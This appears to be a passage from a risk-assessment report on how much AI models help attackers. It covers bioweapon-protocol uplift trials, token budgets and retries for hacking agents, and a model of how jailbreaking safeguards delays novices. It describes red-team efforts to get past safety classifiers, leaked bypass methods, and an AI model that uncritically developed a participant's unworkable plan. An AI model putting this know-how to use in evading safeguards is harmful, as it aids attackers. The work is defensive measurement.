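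The main problem is that the experts and students used different models, which a larger sample would not have fixed. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version with its safeguards. A permissive text search found refusals in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert conversations. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology or because their model refused less often, and the experiment can't separate the two.

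More recent trials have focused on trained biologists. Anthropic describes several in its system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. In one, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence had 16 working hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

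| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent, without a participant | 5 | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than an internet-only group of six. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt still had two critical failures, so every group scored zero if success means a working protocol. Counting failures is a more sensitive measure, but it doesn't translate directly into a chance of success, since reducing fatal errors from six to four still leaves a procedure that fails.

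In the Anthropic trial, the agent made about as few errors as the biologists who used the same model. Its protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of theirs, so an ordinary biologist's expertise may add little to the model's work on this kind of written task. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone. If a model can do most of the writing, novices and trained biologists might produce protocols of similar quality with its help. The Anthropic trial had no novices, so it didn't test this.

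In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and considered the results consistent with those of earlier models. They noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate how much the model would help an attacker, from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Several specialists independently said that the model helps most where the user knows least. One of them cautioned that it might seem this way because people find it hard to spot errors outside their own field. If so, part of the apparent benefit to less knowledgeable users is false confidence.

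In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model didn't cross the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The first judgement suggests that capable attackers may gain a good deal, but it doesn't compare them with novices.

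Combining separate trials won't fill that gap. The eight-week laboratory trial of novices measured physical work with 2025 models, while Anthropic measured written plans over 16 hours with 2026 models. Even Anthropic's groups are hard to compare. The biologists with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than those with the newer Opus 4.6, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days rather than three.

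Equal gains in writing protocols can also lead to unequal gains in overall success. Suppose AI raises the chance of writing a workable protocol from 20% to 40% for both novices and skilled biologists, and that a skilled biologist can carry out such a protocol half the time but a novice only 2% of the time. The biologist's overall chance of success rises from 10% to 20%, and the novice's from 0.4% to 0.8%. Both chances double, but the biologist gains 25 times as many percentage points. A trial that ends with a written plan will not measure this difference.

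### Ceilings, recruitment and experts who use AI badly

Task difficulty can determine whether novices or skilled people appear to gain more from AI. On an easy task, skilled people may already succeed so often that AI can add little. This ceiling effect can make AI look useless to them. On a very hard task, AI helps some skilled people succeed, but novices fail with or without it, so it looks useless to novices. Novices can also reach a ceiling. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small laboratory study from 2025, most participants without AI succeeded, which left little room to measure a benefit.

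The remedy is a series of tasks ranging from easy to very hard. Each class should have some tasks on which roughly 20% to 80% of its members succeed without AI, and several tasks should suit both classes. This overlap lets researchers measure everyone's ability on a common scale. They can then estimate how much AI raises the difficulty of the tasks each class can do, without relying on a single task that might favour one class. Recording completion times also helps, because people who already succeed at nearly every task can still get faster.

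Recruitment creates a different kind of bias. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), an evaluation of Meta's Llama 3 model, compared 31 people with experience of offensive security and 31 technical employees without it. All were Meta employees. Of the 141 who volunteered, 97 were eligible and 62 completed the study. People who complete such a study may be more interested in AI or have more free time than those who drop out, and malicious hackers might be more motivated than either group.

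The researchers also sorted people by self-reported experience, and people can misjudge their own skill. Such mistakes usually make the classes look more alike. Suppose AI improves true novices' results by 10 percentage points and skilled people's by 2. If 30% of the people classed as novices are really skilled, the measured gain for that class is 7.6 points, and the gap between the classes falls from 8 points to 5.6. OpenAI had a similar problem in its 2024 study, where the students turned out to be more educated and experienced than intended, with a median age of 25. A short practical test before the trial would sort people more reliably. Researchers should then assign AI access at random within each class, so that chance doesn't put most of the strongest experts in one group.

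The order of the work also affects the comparison. Everyone in the Meta study worked for an hour without the language model and then for an hour with it, so they had already learned about the target by the second hour. If skilled people learn faster, their extra progress could look like a larger benefit from AI. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people to work either with or without the model, or by giving the model first to half of the novices and half of the skilled people and using a different target in the second hour.

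Skilled people may also be bad at using AI. In OpenAI's study, about half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found that experience with language models had no effect on accuracy, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect. Some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it. If a fifth of experts ignore a model and the whole group gains an average of 4 points, those who do use it gain about 5, assuming access makes no difference to the rest.

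The 4-point gain is appropriate if real attackers would ignore AI as often as the volunteers did. The gain among practised users is more relevant for a worst-case estimate, or for attackers who have months to learn. Most of the specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should have AI training or already know the tools. The standard also warns that training can distort the comparison, for example if people with AI forget that they can still search the internet.

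An awkward interface can discourage people from using a model, so researchers should test the interface on both novices and skilled people before the trial. They could also give everyone several weeks of practice on unrelated tasks and measure the uplift before and after. If skilled people gain less than novices before the practice but more after it, the first measurement mostly reflected their unfamiliarity with AI, and a curve for skilled attackers should use the second.

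## What money, compute and persistence add

Unlike volunteers in a trial, real attackers can pay for more computation, leave an AI agent running overnight and keep trying for as long as they like. For harms that take place entirely on computers, an analyst can measure what this adds by testing the agent alone and recording how often it succeeds within a given number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. This produces a success curve for an automated system, with effort measured in tokens.

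### From a budget to a number of runs

To place an attacker class on this curve, an analyst divides its budget by the price of tokens, then decides how many tokens to give each run. A recent test gives realistic figures for both. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. That is about $2.30 per million tokens. At this price, the budgets in RAND's five levels would pay for the following.

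| Level | Budget | Tokens | Median runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 430 million | 6 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 4.3 billion | 60 |
| OC3 | $1 million | 430 billion | 6,000 |
| OC4 | $10 million | 4.3 trillion | 60,000 |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 430 trillion | 6 million |

An attacker wouldn't spend the whole OC2 budget on tokens, but even a tenth of it covers six runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, so one run would probably be enough. For targets like this one, a bigger budget pays for attacks on more of them but barely changes the chance of success against each. Money also can't make up for a weaker model, at least here, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

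GPT-6.2 Astra's runs varied a lot in cost. The fastest took about five hours, compared with a median of 15.4 hours, and cost about $50. If the fastest run was also the cheapest, the success rate is about 8% at a budget of $50 and 50% at $168. A test that stopped every run at $50 would have made the model look as if it rarely succeeds. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a median cost of $429, so a success curve plotted against dollars can go out of date within months.

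These prices are for an easier task than a real attack, because no security team was watching the network and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security also reports that a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

The price per token depends on the model and on how the tester counts tokens, so converting money to tokens requires some care. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and providers usually charge less for text they have already stored. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how agents use long runs, includes this stored text in its totals and argues that leaving it out would shift a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. However, that shift would change the chance of success shown for a given budget. Testers can avoid the problem by recording each run's cost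 in dollars.

### How much a larger budget helps

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how success changes with the token limit on a set of narrow cyber tasks, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness and retrieve a hidden string. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed as many as 50 million. Agents would have failed all of these tasks under the 2.5 million limit used in much of AISI's earlier work.

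Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. To show what this could mean for risk assessment, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Until the curve starts to flatten, a tenfold increase in budget would add about 18 points, whether from $10 to $100 or from $1,000 to $10,000, so the first few hundred dollars would raise success far more than the next few hundred.

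With a limit of 50 million tokens, these test runs cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60.

AISI also estimates each model's 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in the horizon was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. An analyst who relies on tests with small budgets could underestimate both what attackers can do now and how soon they will be able to do more.

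Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time a person needs for a task, $T$, with the fewest tokens that any agent used to solve it. The data covered 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The relationship was approximately

$$\text{tokens needed} \propto T^{\,b}, \quad b \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. We can use this to roughly estimate the cost of untested attacks. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. By this estimate, an attack that takes an expert 100 hours would need at least 90 to 150 million tokens, or about $200 to $350 at the price of the Zero Energy runs. Most runs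 would need more, because 30 million was the minimum for The Last Ones.

The formula is only reliable over a modest range. AISI says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work, but these examples don't fit AISI's own exponent. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even an exponent of 1.0 would turn a few thousand tokens into only several million. For week-long attacks, an analyst should allow for token use anywhere between the formula's estimate and AISI's examples.

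### Where extra compute stops helping

With 20 times the token budget, the agents' task horizon rose from 2 hours to 14. If they failed only because they ran out of tokens, it should have risen to at least 40 hours, so some failures probably have causes that more tokens don't fix.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked for these limits by raising budgets above the usual level in five fields outside security.

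| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
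| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The medical result is stronger evidence than the software results that larger budgets can add little. Using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference in the medical case, while the software budgets were already large and less than doubled. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, however, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

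The difference seems to depend largely on whether the agent can tell that it has failed. An agent that tries to break into a system usually finds out quickly whether it worked, while one that gives medical advice has nothing to check the advice against. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by telling agents whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25.2 points to the score with feedback and 9.3 points without it. More than 90% of the runs without feedback in mathematics, medicine and software engineering ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, so a larger budget would have done little for them.

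Compute will probably help less with biological weapons than with hacking, because an experiment may take weeks to show whether a protocol works, and using more tokens doesn't shorten the wait.

A curve can also flatten for different reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest model McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off because it was stuck, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Analysts should check that a plateau holds for the current version of a model before using it as the ceiling of a success curve.

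### One long run or many short ones

An attacker can spend 100 million tokens on a single long run or on ten runs of 10 million. A long run gives the agent more room to explore and correct mistakes, while several short runs let it start again if one approach fails. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at the largest budget they tested. They counted the ten short runs as a success if any of them succeeded, which suits an attacker who can recognise a successful run. The short runs did better on average in all five fields, by 18.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 2.8 in mathematics and software engineering. Some of the newest models did worse in mathematics when their budget was split.

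The comparison did not include the cyber tasks, where splitting the budget could leave every run too short to succeed. Ten runs of 10 million tokens on The Last Ones would probably all fail, because the first successes needed 30 million. It makes sense to give each run enough tokens to finish the task and use any that remain for more runs.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposes choosing run length by cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high for very short runs because hardly any succeed. It falls as runs get longer, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong.

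In AISI's example, 2 million tokens gave a 5% success rate and 50 million gave 30%. Short runs therefore use at most 40 million tokens per success on average, and long runs at most 167 million. Short runs seem to need about a quarter as many tokens, but this holds only if the 5% applies to every task. If one task in twenty is easy and the others are impossible within 2 million tokens, an attacker who repeats short runs will solve only the easy tasks.

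### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an attacker has a 5% chance per try against every target, 20 tries against the same target give a 64% chance of at least one success. If instead half of all targets can't be breached and the other half can be breached with a 10% chance per try, the average for a single try is still 5%, but the average chance after 20 tries is only 44% (half of 88%). After 100 tries, the chances in the two cases are 99% and 50%. An analyst who has measured only the average for a single try can't tell which case applies.

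Repeating the test on each target can show whether all targets are equally vulnerable or some are weaker than others. If every target has a 5% chance of being breached per try, about 36% will survive 20 tries. In the mixed case, 56% will. Too few repeats can hide weak targets. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five runs solve it, which sensibly excludes lucky successes. But a target with a 10% chance per try would meet that threshold only 8% of the time, although an attacker with 20 tries would breach it 88% of the time.

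The average must also come from enough attempts. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of the 10 attempts that AISI first reported. At a 30% success rate per try, the chance of at least one success in five tries would be 83%. But three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, which puts that chance between 29% and more than 99%.

### What an attacker can gain for $36

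An attacker whose attempt fails can do more than start again. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with 8 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The computing time cost less than $36, and the attacker could not use a stronger model or outside help.

The researchers began with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model that anyone can download and alter. They used 54 challenges from a hacking competition for high-school students to improve the agent and another 36 to test it. With one run of at most 20 steps per challenge, the original agent solved 58% of the test challenges.

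Wei and colleagues then tried five strategies. They ran the agent repeatedly, allowed it more steps, had the model revise its instructions after each failure, trained it on its own successful runs, and had it redesign the way the agent works. Revising the instructions helped most. Within the $36 budget, it raised success from the original agent's 58% to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. It also did better than plain repetition with very little extra computation.

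The gain includes ordinary retries, because the original agent had one try and the improved one had several. An analyst whose success curve already counts repeated tries should add only what the other strategies contribute, or the retries will be counted twice. The test was also small, with 36 challenges, so the rise from 58% to 81% means about eight more were solved. Newer models would solve many of these challenges on the first try, so the 40% figure is out of date as an estimate of what $36 adds today.

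The more lasting result concerns targets that an attacker can't reset. Attackers can try as often as they like against a program they have copied to their own computer, but not against a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues assume only one try against targets like this, so any improvement has to come from preparation, which needs more computation. Training the agent on 33 of its own successes helped. Longer training made its attempts more alike, which raised its first-try success on the practice challenges but reduced the benefit of trying again. An attacker with only one chance would therefore want a different agent from one who can retry freely.

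### What limits retrying

Most targets fall between these extremes, and every failure carries some risk that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of success, and a failed try ends the attempt with probability $d$. The chance of success within $n$ tries is then

$$p\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}, \quad \text{where } r = (1-p)(1-d)$$

| Chance that a failure ends the attempt | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | Unlimited tries |
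|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 21% | 45% | 51% |
| 20% | 5% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Detection limits an attacker's chance of success, and more money doesn't raise that limit. If one failed try in five ends the attack, an attacker with unlimited tries still succeeds only 21% of the time. This limit applies to attackers who want a particular victim, such as a spy who needs one company's files. A ransomware gang that would accept any victim can move on to the next company, so detection mostly just delays it.

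Almost all the tests in this section leave out detection. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, for example, an agent was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) instead used AI agents to defend networks against an attacking agent. In two simulated networks, the attacker captured everything when there was no defender and nothing against the most effective defence. On a more complex company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of machines it took over by 45%. Across all the tests, defenders reduced attackers' success from 41–100% to 0–55%.

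The defenders also repaired weaknesses during the attack, so these figures combine the effects of detection and better security. The figures also depend on the defender's competence. When a smaller model defended the company network, it spotted the attacker ten times as quickly but then locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the smaller model, though this result does not favour it.

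*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets improved agents' results on hacking challenges but brought no meaningful gain on a task where agents investigated security incidents. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues may therefore be too optimistic in arguing that attack and defence will improve together because both use the same models. The finding on defence comes from one task, though, so the difference may not be general.

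Physical work limits retries more severely, because each one uses up materials and time. Clymer and colleagues limit a novice to $30,000. If each attempt at a laboratory procedure costs $5,000 and takes three months, the novice can afford six tries in a year and a half. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26%. A thousand times as many tokens would not raise that chance unless the advice made each try more likely to work. Buying more materials may also make detection more likely.

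### What still separates a novice from an expert

When no one is defending the target, AI agents have removed most of the difference in hacking that RAND's human trial set out to measure. Participants in that trial spent up to eight hours on its challenges, and hardly any of them solved the harder ones. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus models from early 2026. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used plain instructions that required no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

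One model used changes that another had left on the target, which saved it time and money, so some of the times may be slightly too short. Sperisen and colleagues point out that this could also happen after a real attack if the victim doesn't clean up properly. A bigger limitation is that researchers ran the agent and did not test whether novices would install it, think to use it or notice when it was stuck. Still, a novice who did those things would probably do about as well as an expert on these challenges, because neither could improve much on an agent that solves everything.

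Experts should keep an advantage in work that the challenges left out, such as choosing the target and knowing what is worth stealing. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents were very good at tasks with clear directions and did worse without them. Those were 2025 models. The newer models that broke into Zero Energy received only an objective, but AISI had chosen both the objective and the network.

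An expert also has the advantage of being able to pick out a model's good answers. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that repeated runs often help less than they could because the model fails to select the right answer from those it has produced. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar problem within single runs. When they scored only the first or last answer instead of the best one, success fell on most sets of tasks, and on medical questions models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. An expert's judgement should matter less in hacking, where success is usually obvious, than in planning a laboratory procedure.

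Nobody knows how much an attacker's skill helps an agent avoid detection. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An experienced hacker might tell the agent to work slowly, or recognise when to stop. If that reduced the chance that a failure ends the attempt from 20% to 5%, the chance of success in 20 tries would rise from 21% to 45%, according to the table above, with the same agent and budget.

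A novice's agent also can't do physical work, which was where most of the volunteers in Hong's laboratory failed.

A trial could measure how much of the hacking gap between novices and experts remains when both direct the same agent, with the same token budget, against a defended network. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker, and that a person steering them might improve their results.

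### How long attackers persist

How much retrying raises average success depends on how many attackers do it. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of success. Among novices, 80% give up after one failed try, 15% after five and 5% after twenty. Among organised groups, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The novices' average success is then 11% and the groups' is 46%, although both use the same agent against the same targets. If one failure in five is detected and ends the attack, the averages fall to 7% and 18%, because many attackers are stopped before they use all their tries.

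These shares are invented, and agents may be changing the real ones. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think tank's analysis of a campaign that used Claude Code, notes that human operators normally need hours or days to complete the steps of an attack, which limits a campaign's pace. An agent can work through the night unattended. After entering Claude in hacking competitions, Anthropic said that it is arguably easier to add agents than to find more human experts. Both changes should help novices and individuals most, since organised groups already have staff to share the work.

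An agent's persistence depends partly on its design. Wei and colleagues removed the function for giving up from the agent they started with so that it would work longer on each challenge. A novice who downloads an agent that retries 20 times by default gets the persistence of an organised group without needing patience. In the example above, that would raise the novices' average from 11% to 64%, as long as nobody is watching the target. The analyst should record this as a change in the persistence distribution and keep the curve the same.

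For an automated attack, persistence is best measured by how much money the attacker will spend on tokens before giving up. Elapsed time is less useful because in a three-week attack, a novice may have worked every evening or may have started an agent and checked it once a week.

The studies described earlier give mostly indirect evidence on persistence. The times in RAND's levels rise from days to years. It's reasonable to expect that order, but the times are definitions, not records of when attackers quit. The 16% dropout rate among Hong's volunteers is weak evidence of how often criminals would quit, because criminals have more to gain from success and more to lose by continuing.

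Developers' records of misuse could provide better data on persistence. For each banned account, a company could work out how much the user spent between the first malicious request and the last. Many of these users would have continued without the ban, so the analyst should treat a ban as the point where observation ended, as in the Kaplan–Meier method, and not as a decision to give up. People who move to another account or another company's model would still look as if they had quit. Until such data are available, it is safer to calculate the risk with both a short and a long persistence distribution for each attacker class, and to include a case in which novices have an AI agent that doesn't give up.

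## Which model each attacker can use

AISI switched off the safeguards on the models that broke into Zero Energy, and few attackers can do the same with a model that new. Most have to choose between the newest models, which refuse some requests, and older ones whose refusals they can remove. An analyst needs to know which models a class of attacker can get before putting a test result on that class's curve. Attackers can get a model by six main routes.

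| Route | What the attacker gets | Who can plausibly use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | The newest public models, with safeguards | Every class |
| Vetted access | The newest models with fewer safeguards | Skilled people at approved organisations, and groups or states that recruit one or steal an account |
| Open-weight model | A model some months behind, with removable safeguards | Every class, though novices may depend on someone else's server |
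| Fine-tuned model | An open-weight model with extra training for the harm | People who know machine learning, and anyone they share it with |
| Stolen weights | A closed model without safeguards | A few states, and perhaps an insider |
| A state's own model | Depends on the country's AI industry | State programmes |

Testers have measured the first and third routes many times. The evidence on the last two is mostly judgement.

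### Safeguards as extra working time

Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards on a public service as something that takes up an attacker's time. Their model covers only novices who act alone and have less than $30,000. It measures effort as the time $T$ that novices invest, so the persistence distribution is $f_T(t)$. Experts estimate this distribution and two success curves: $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ for novices without the AI model and $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ for novices who have it without safeguards.

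The developer then measures how much the safeguards slow people down. Specialists write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need, and a red team (people paid to get past the safeguards) tries to get the model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. A real attacker has a harder job because they need the answers in a useful sequence, while red-teamers can take the requests in any order.

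Account bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers' work, so the developer leaves their accounts open and adds time to their totals whenever a real user would have lost access. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to regain access after a ban. Experts adjust that figure to account for illegal ways of regaining access that the team can't use.

The developer combines these results into $E(r)$, the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get $r$ requests answered. The success curve with safeguards, $p_{\text{post}}$, then follows from the rule

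$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

$Q$ is the number of requests an unimpeded novice makes per day, so someone with the unprotected model would reach request $r$ on day $r/Q$. Someone facing safeguards reaches that request $E(r)$ days later, with the same chance of success.

For example, 50 requests at 5 a day take 10 days. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per request, $E(50)$ is 25 days, and the attacker has the same chance of success on day 35 as they would have had on day 10. When each request adds the same $e$ days, the safeguards stretch the whole curve by a factor of

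$$k = 1 + Qe$$

which is 3.5 in this example. An attacker who gives up after a month gets only as far as the unprotected model would have taken them in about nine days.

### From delay to risk

Clymer and colleagues calculate the uplift in yearly risk from these curves, the expected number of attempts per year, $a$, and the expected damage per success, $D$:

$$U = aD\left[\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt - \int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt\right]$$

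The paper's equation for risk without AI has $p_{\text{pre}}$ where this one has $p_{\text{none}}$. The $p_{\text{pre}}$ appears to be a misprint, because the paper defines $p_{\text{none}}$ as the success curve without an AI assistant. The printed equation would also give a model without safeguards an uplift of zero, however dangerous the model was.

Suppose 50 novices a year make an attempt and work for an average of 2.7 months. Each month adds 0.1 percentage points to a novice's chance of success without AI and 1 point with the unprotected model. Safeguards that stretch the curve by a factor of 3.5 reduce the gain with the model to 0.29 points a month.

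| | Average success | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.27% | 0.14 |
| Model without safeguards | 2.7% | 1.35 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.77% | 0.39 |

The correct uplift is about 0.25 successes a year. The printed equation gives −0.96, which would mean that releasing the model prevents about one successful attack a year.

The rule can also produce a negative uplift without a misprint. The model in this example makes novices ten times as fast, and safeguards reduce that to 2.9 times. If the model made them only twice as fast, the same safeguards would leave them at 0.57 times their speed without AI. Real attackers would presumably stop using a model that slowed them down, so an analyst should never let $p_{\text{post}}$ fall below $p_{\text{none}}$.

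Using the average delay for everyone causes a different error. $E(r)$ is a random variable because some people are better than others at getting past safeguards. Suppose one novice in ten loses no time and the rest lose 0.56 days per request, which keeps the average at half a day. The class then succeeds about 18% more often than it would if everyone had the average delay, and the tenth who lose no time account for about 30% of the successes.

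### What the model assumes

Besides the two-week minimum for an attempt, the model has five assumptions:

- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they start evenly through the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards.
- Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

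Clymer and colleagues say that a developer can make all of their assumptions conservative, for example by choosing a high value for $Q$. This is harder to do for the first and third assumptions. If news about a powerful model inspires more people to try, $a$ rises, but the increase won't appear in any success curve.

The last assumption suits someone who asks a chatbot for laboratory advice and spends the rest of the day at the bench, but not someone hacking with an agent, which may send thousands of requests overnight. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, or that happen before a developer can react. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the work, presents it as one possible approach that developers will need to adapt to other threats.

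### How long evasion takes in practice

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives some idea of the size of $E(r)$. The company held a public challenge in which people tried to get a chatbot to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers, protected the chatbot. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

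Fifty hours for eight questions is about six hours per question. At that rate, 50 requests would add about 310 hours, or 39 eight-hour days, which is more than the 25 days in the example above. But the 50-hour average covers only the four who finished. The other 335 stopped before finishing, so the typical time needed is probably well above 50 hours.

The challenge was easier than real misuse in some ways and harder in others. A grader told participants how well they were doing, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real attacker gets no such feedback and may act on a wrong answer. But Anthropic warned that the classifiers it released could be easier to get past than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and aimed to block fewer harmless requests. It also expected attackers to improve with practice.

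The answers people obtained scored about 30% lower than the unprotected model's, on average across the eight questions. Anthropic thinks this was largely because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score. If evasion does degrade the answers, an analyst who counts each one as a fully answered request will overestimate the attacker's progress. Clymer's 0-to-1 grades allow for this, since an answer that is 70% as useful can count as 0.7 of a request.

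Skill at getting past safeguards is also different from skill at causing the harm. An experienced virologist may be much worse at evading a classifier than a teenager who knows no biology. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of methods for evading safeguards in cyber security separates the two, with one score for how much a method adds to an attacker's existing tools and another for how much effort and skill with language models it takes to use. The skilled class therefore won't necessarily have a smaller delay per request, and its main advantage may be that it needs fewer answers. If each request is delayed by half a day, a skilled attacker's 10 requests add 5 days, while a novice's 50 add 25.

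### When a skilled person shares a method

A single novice curve stops working once someone publishes a reliable way past the safeguards. Suppose a skilled person spends 50 hours finding a method that works on nearly every question and posts it online. $E(r)$ falls almost to zero for every novice who reads the post, even though none of them has become any more skilled. If a share $s$ of novices has the method, the average curve for the class is

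$$(1-s)\,p_{\text{post}}(t) + s\,p_{\text{pre}}(t)$$

and $s$ can jump from near 0 to near 1 in a week. In the example with 50 attempts a year, expected successes would rise from 0.39 to 1.35 a year if the method kept working. Attempts are also no longer independent, because the same post helps all of the novices at once. An analyst who averages over years with and without a leak will get the right expected number of successes but underestimate the chance of several in the same year.

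Clymer and colleagues deal with this mostly by having the developer keep measuring. Their hypothetical developer pays people to report ways past the safeguards, buys others on black markets, and retrains its filters every 24 hours. The red team keeps working after release and can use anything that appears online. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

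The simulations also include a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed of the unprotected model. In the earlier example, an attacker on day 35 has made as much progress as they would have made in 10 days without safeguards. If a way around the safeguards leaks that day, 20 days later the attacker will have made the equivalent of 30 days' progress without safeguards, compared with about 16 if the safeguards had held.

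The pseudo-code for this simulation seems to contain another slip. It calculates the attacker's total chance of success after the leak, then adds the chance from before the leak, which the total already includes. Removing that addition prevents the risk from appearing to jump on the day of the leak.

With the paper's example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. In the 50-attempt example, about 11 novices are active at any time, and a leak adds about 0.08 expected successes per month, or 0.96 over a year. Anthropic's 2025 report says simple fixes to its classifiers often take 1 to 10 days, while flaws in the basic design may take weeks or months to fix.

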